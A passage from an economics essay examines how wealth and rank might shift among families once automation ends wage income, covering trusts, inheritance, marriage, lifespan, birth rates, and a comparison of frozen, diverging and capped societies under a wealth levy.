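Dividing a fortune among many heirs could still lower a family's rank, because other families' fortunes grow as well. If two families start equally rich, but one has four heirs per generation and the other has one, each heir in the larger family will have a quarter as much after one generation and about a thousandth as much after 150 years. Having twice as many heirs is enough to cancel the advantage of growing by 27 instead of 24 percent a year. Alexander imagines plutocrats using artificial wombs and robot nannies to raise thousands or even millions of children.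 A trillionaire with a million heirs would leave them $1 million each. But this only changes how rich families rank relative to one another, since Rosa's granddaughter gains no money when an owner divides his fortune among his own children.

A trust can protect a fortune from the people who inherit it. A founder might put $1 billion into a trust that earns 30 percent a year, reinvests nine tenths of the income and pays the rest to her descendants. They share $30 million in the first year but can't touch the capital, which grows by 27 percent a year. An heir who wastes his allowance still gets a larger one the next year. Trammell and Patel expect such arrangements to spread, partly because it may be easier to bind an AI to a policy than to bind a person. Governments could restrict these trusts, just as most Western countries abolished the fee tail, an older way of keeping estates in one family,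 a century or two ago.

Firstlinks, an investment website, argues that rich families are unlikely to stay rich, because their descendants' talent and temperament drift back towards the average and one of them will eventually lose the fortune. It concludes that there will be no permanent underclass because there is no permanent elite.

Historical evidence supports the claim about the elite. According to Elm Wealth's *The Missing Billionaires*, if the richest families had spent moderately, paid their taxes and invested in the stock market over the past century, they would have tens of thousands of billionaire heirs today. Current rich lists contain no such heirs. Elm Wealth thinks many of these families chose reasonable investments but put the wrong amounts into them and also spent too much.

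But the conclusion about the underclass doesn't follow. Newcomers who had earned money used to replace ruined families. Under full automation, a spendthrift heir's money instead goes to whoever owns the machines, land and antiques he spends it on. If a tenth of the owning families ruined themselves in each generation, only about a third would be left after ten generations, and nobody from below would have replaced the others. Trammell and Patel think a family that squandered its capital could essentially never recover. They suggest that governments might even need to limit how fast people spend, so that nobody uses up the assets their descendants will need to live on.

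Marrying a rich person could make someone with no property rich in a day. Very few people could rise this way, since even if every billionaire married someone without property, only about one person in two million would marry into wealth. Marriage contracts could also keep the money from the spouse, though the children might still inherit it.

Whom the rich marry also affects how long fortunes last. If two equally rich people marry and have two children, each child can inherit as much as each parent had. If a rich person marries someone with nothing and they have two children, each child can inherit only half as much. Over a generation, that reduces the child's inheritance by about as much as if the fortune had grown 24 percent a year instead of 27 percent.

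### Very long lives

Today, young people earn wages and save some of them for old age. Their savings pay for equipment that raises the wages of the next generation of workers. Without wages, the young would lose both their income from work and the benefit they get from older people's savings. Trammell and Patel expect the gap between generations to grow enormously unless parents give their children much more of their wealth while still alive.

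If people lived to 150 and had children at 30, those children would inherit at 120. They might be hundreds or thousands of times richer in their last 30 years than before. Such a society could look extremely unequal on any given day, even if everyone eventually became rich.

If nobody died, those turns would never come. Alexander imagines a galaxy a thousand years after the transition, with 8 billion people who were alive at the start and 92 billion born later. The older people have been investing the whole time, and they are "as gods" to newcomers who have only this year's payment.

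The size of this gap depends on how the basic income changes over time. If the payment stays fixed while investments grow by 24 percent a year, money saved 30 years ago is worth about 635 times as much as the same amount saved today. Growth that fast could hardly last for a thousand years, but a few decades of it would be enough to prevent later savers from catching up. If the payment grows at the same rate as all fortunes, someone who has saved for a thousand years has about ten times as much as someone who has saved for a hundred. Parents could narrow the gap further with gifts to their children, but people whose parents owned nothing would have to rely on the state.

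Death also limits how far the best investors can get ahead. In the model from *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies, Quasi Non-Ergodicity and Wealth Inequality* (2020), investors with more accurate beliefs die before they can profit much from them. If everyone lived forever, these investors would eventually take all the others' wealth.

### Buying ability

Today, intelligent and energetic people can turn those qualities into money, but rich people can't buy much more intelligence or energy. A reader of Laine's essay argued that AGI would reverse this. Personal qualities would no longer earn anything, but money could buy knowledge, willpower, health, a happier temperament or more hours awake. People who had improved themselves would be better at getting the next improvement, and eventually nobody else could catch up.

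Buying greater ability might do little for a person's wealth. Someone who made herself four times as intelligent would still earn no wages, and she would invest no better than an unenhanced person if a far more intelligent AI managed both their savings. Greater ability would matter more where people still compete with each other, as in elections, negotiations, sport and courtship. It could also make differences in rank more noticeable, since rich people might think faster, remember more and never fall ill.

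How long the poor would wait depends on prices. If a treatment costs $10 million at first and its price halves every year, it costs less than $10,000 after ten years, which Rosa's granddaughter could afford. The unfairness would be temporary if early buyers only enjoyed better lives during those ten years, but if they used the time to win control of the government, they could keep her from ever getting the treatment.

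### Office, fame, gifts and new settlements

Anyone who can win votes can rise through politics, even without money, but there are few seats. The American Congress has 535 voting members for about 340 million people, or one for every 640,000. A seat brings power and standing, but the salary would be tiny compared with an owner's income. Politicians can affect wealth more by changing what everybody else receives. If a majority voted to double the basic income, Rosa's whole family would be twice as well off within a year, without needing unusual thrift or luck.

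Fame mostly changes standing. Apart from a few star performers, admired people might live on the same payment as their neighbours.

A gift can greatly change a person's wealth, but it depends entirely on the giver. An owner with $1 trillion could give ten friends $1 billion each and lose only 1 percent of his fortune. Mobility through gifts would therefore give people good reason to flatter the rich. A poor family might also rise if something it already owns becomes valuable. Alexander expects authentic old objects to become very valuable because nobody can make more of them, and everything that exists today will be an antique in the far future.

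New settlements in space could change both wealth and standing for many people. Alexander points out that people will have to decide how to divide the property and who pays for the ships, and that each decision is a chance to reduce inequality. If every settler received an equal plot, people who owned nothing on Earth would become landowners. If Earth's wealthy paid for the ships, they could demand most of the land in return. Even then, a settler might become mayor of a town of 5,000 people and matter more there than she could have on Earth.

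### Why birth rates matter if inequality has a ceiling

If governments permanently limited how much richer than the typical person anyone could be, no family could keep increasing its share of the world's wealth by saving. Trammell and Patel point out that a family could still increase its share by having more children.

Today, children in large families inherit less, and their parents have less time and money to spend on each child's education, which lowers the children's wages later. Under full automation, education would no longer affect income. If the state also topped up small inheritances, having more siblings would make a child only slightly poorer.

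Differences in birth rates could have a large effect within a few centuries. If a group makes up 1 percent of the population and has four children per couple while everyone else has two, it will make up more than half of the population after seven generations, provided its children stay in the group and have as many children themselves. If wealth per person is roughly equal, the group will also own more than half of all wealth. Its beliefs will then have far more influence, even though none of its members has risen relative to their neighbours.

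Alexander expects any state that pays a basic income to limit how many children people can have, since one person could otherwise create a million and leave society to support them. Instead, the state could make parents share their payments with extra children, but those children would start life poorer than everyone else.

### Three societies compared

In a frozen society, every fortune grows at the same rate. In a diverging society, some families save more than others, and nothing limits the resulting gap in wealth. In a capped society, the state collects a small part of all wealth each year and returns it in equal shares of capital that people keep invested.

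The table uses the growth rates from the earlier examples. In the capped society, a 3 percent annual levy slows growth, and owners can't avoid it by moving their capital elsewhere.

| | Frozen | Diverging | Capped, with transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of wealth | 27% a year for every owner | 24% or 27% a year, depending on thrift | 24% a year, before the levy and equal grants |
| Absolute mobility over 30 years | Every owner becomes 1,300 times as rich | Owners become 635 or 1,300 times as rich | An owner with 1,000 times the average becomes about 250 times as rich, and a person with nothing reaches 60% of the average |
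| Relative mobility | None | Thriftier families overtake others over centuries | Places can change within decades |
| Weight of wealth held before the transition | Decides every owner's rank for good | Decisive for centuries, then thrift matters more | 40% of an advantage remains after 30 years, and about 0.01% after 300 |

Absolute mobility therefore does little to distinguish these societies, since owners become hundreds of times richer in all of them. But in the frozen and diverging societies, a family like Rosa's that spends its whole basic income gets richer only as fast as the state raises the payment. If the richest owners also earn higher returns in the diverging society, wealth from before the transition may never stop mattering there.

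In the capped society, an advantage or disadvantage shrinks like this:

share of the distance from average wealth that remains = (1 − levy)^years

Under the levy, an owner who starts with 1,000 times the average wealth still has about 400 times the average after 30 years, 49 times after a century, and 1.1 times after 300 years. If a family's wealth persistently grows by 27 percent while others' grows by 24 percent, it settles at about 4.6 times the average instead of pulling away forever, so the levy acts as a ceiling without a legal maximum.

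If all families saved equally, the levy would shrink the gaps in wealth between them without changing their order. But when the gaps are small, ordinary differences in thrift, luck or family size are enough to change the order. A family that starts with two thirds of another's wealth overtakes it in about 17 years if its wealth grows 27 percent a year and the other's grows 24 percent, even without the levy. A move up the ranking would also bring much less extra wealth than in the other two societies.
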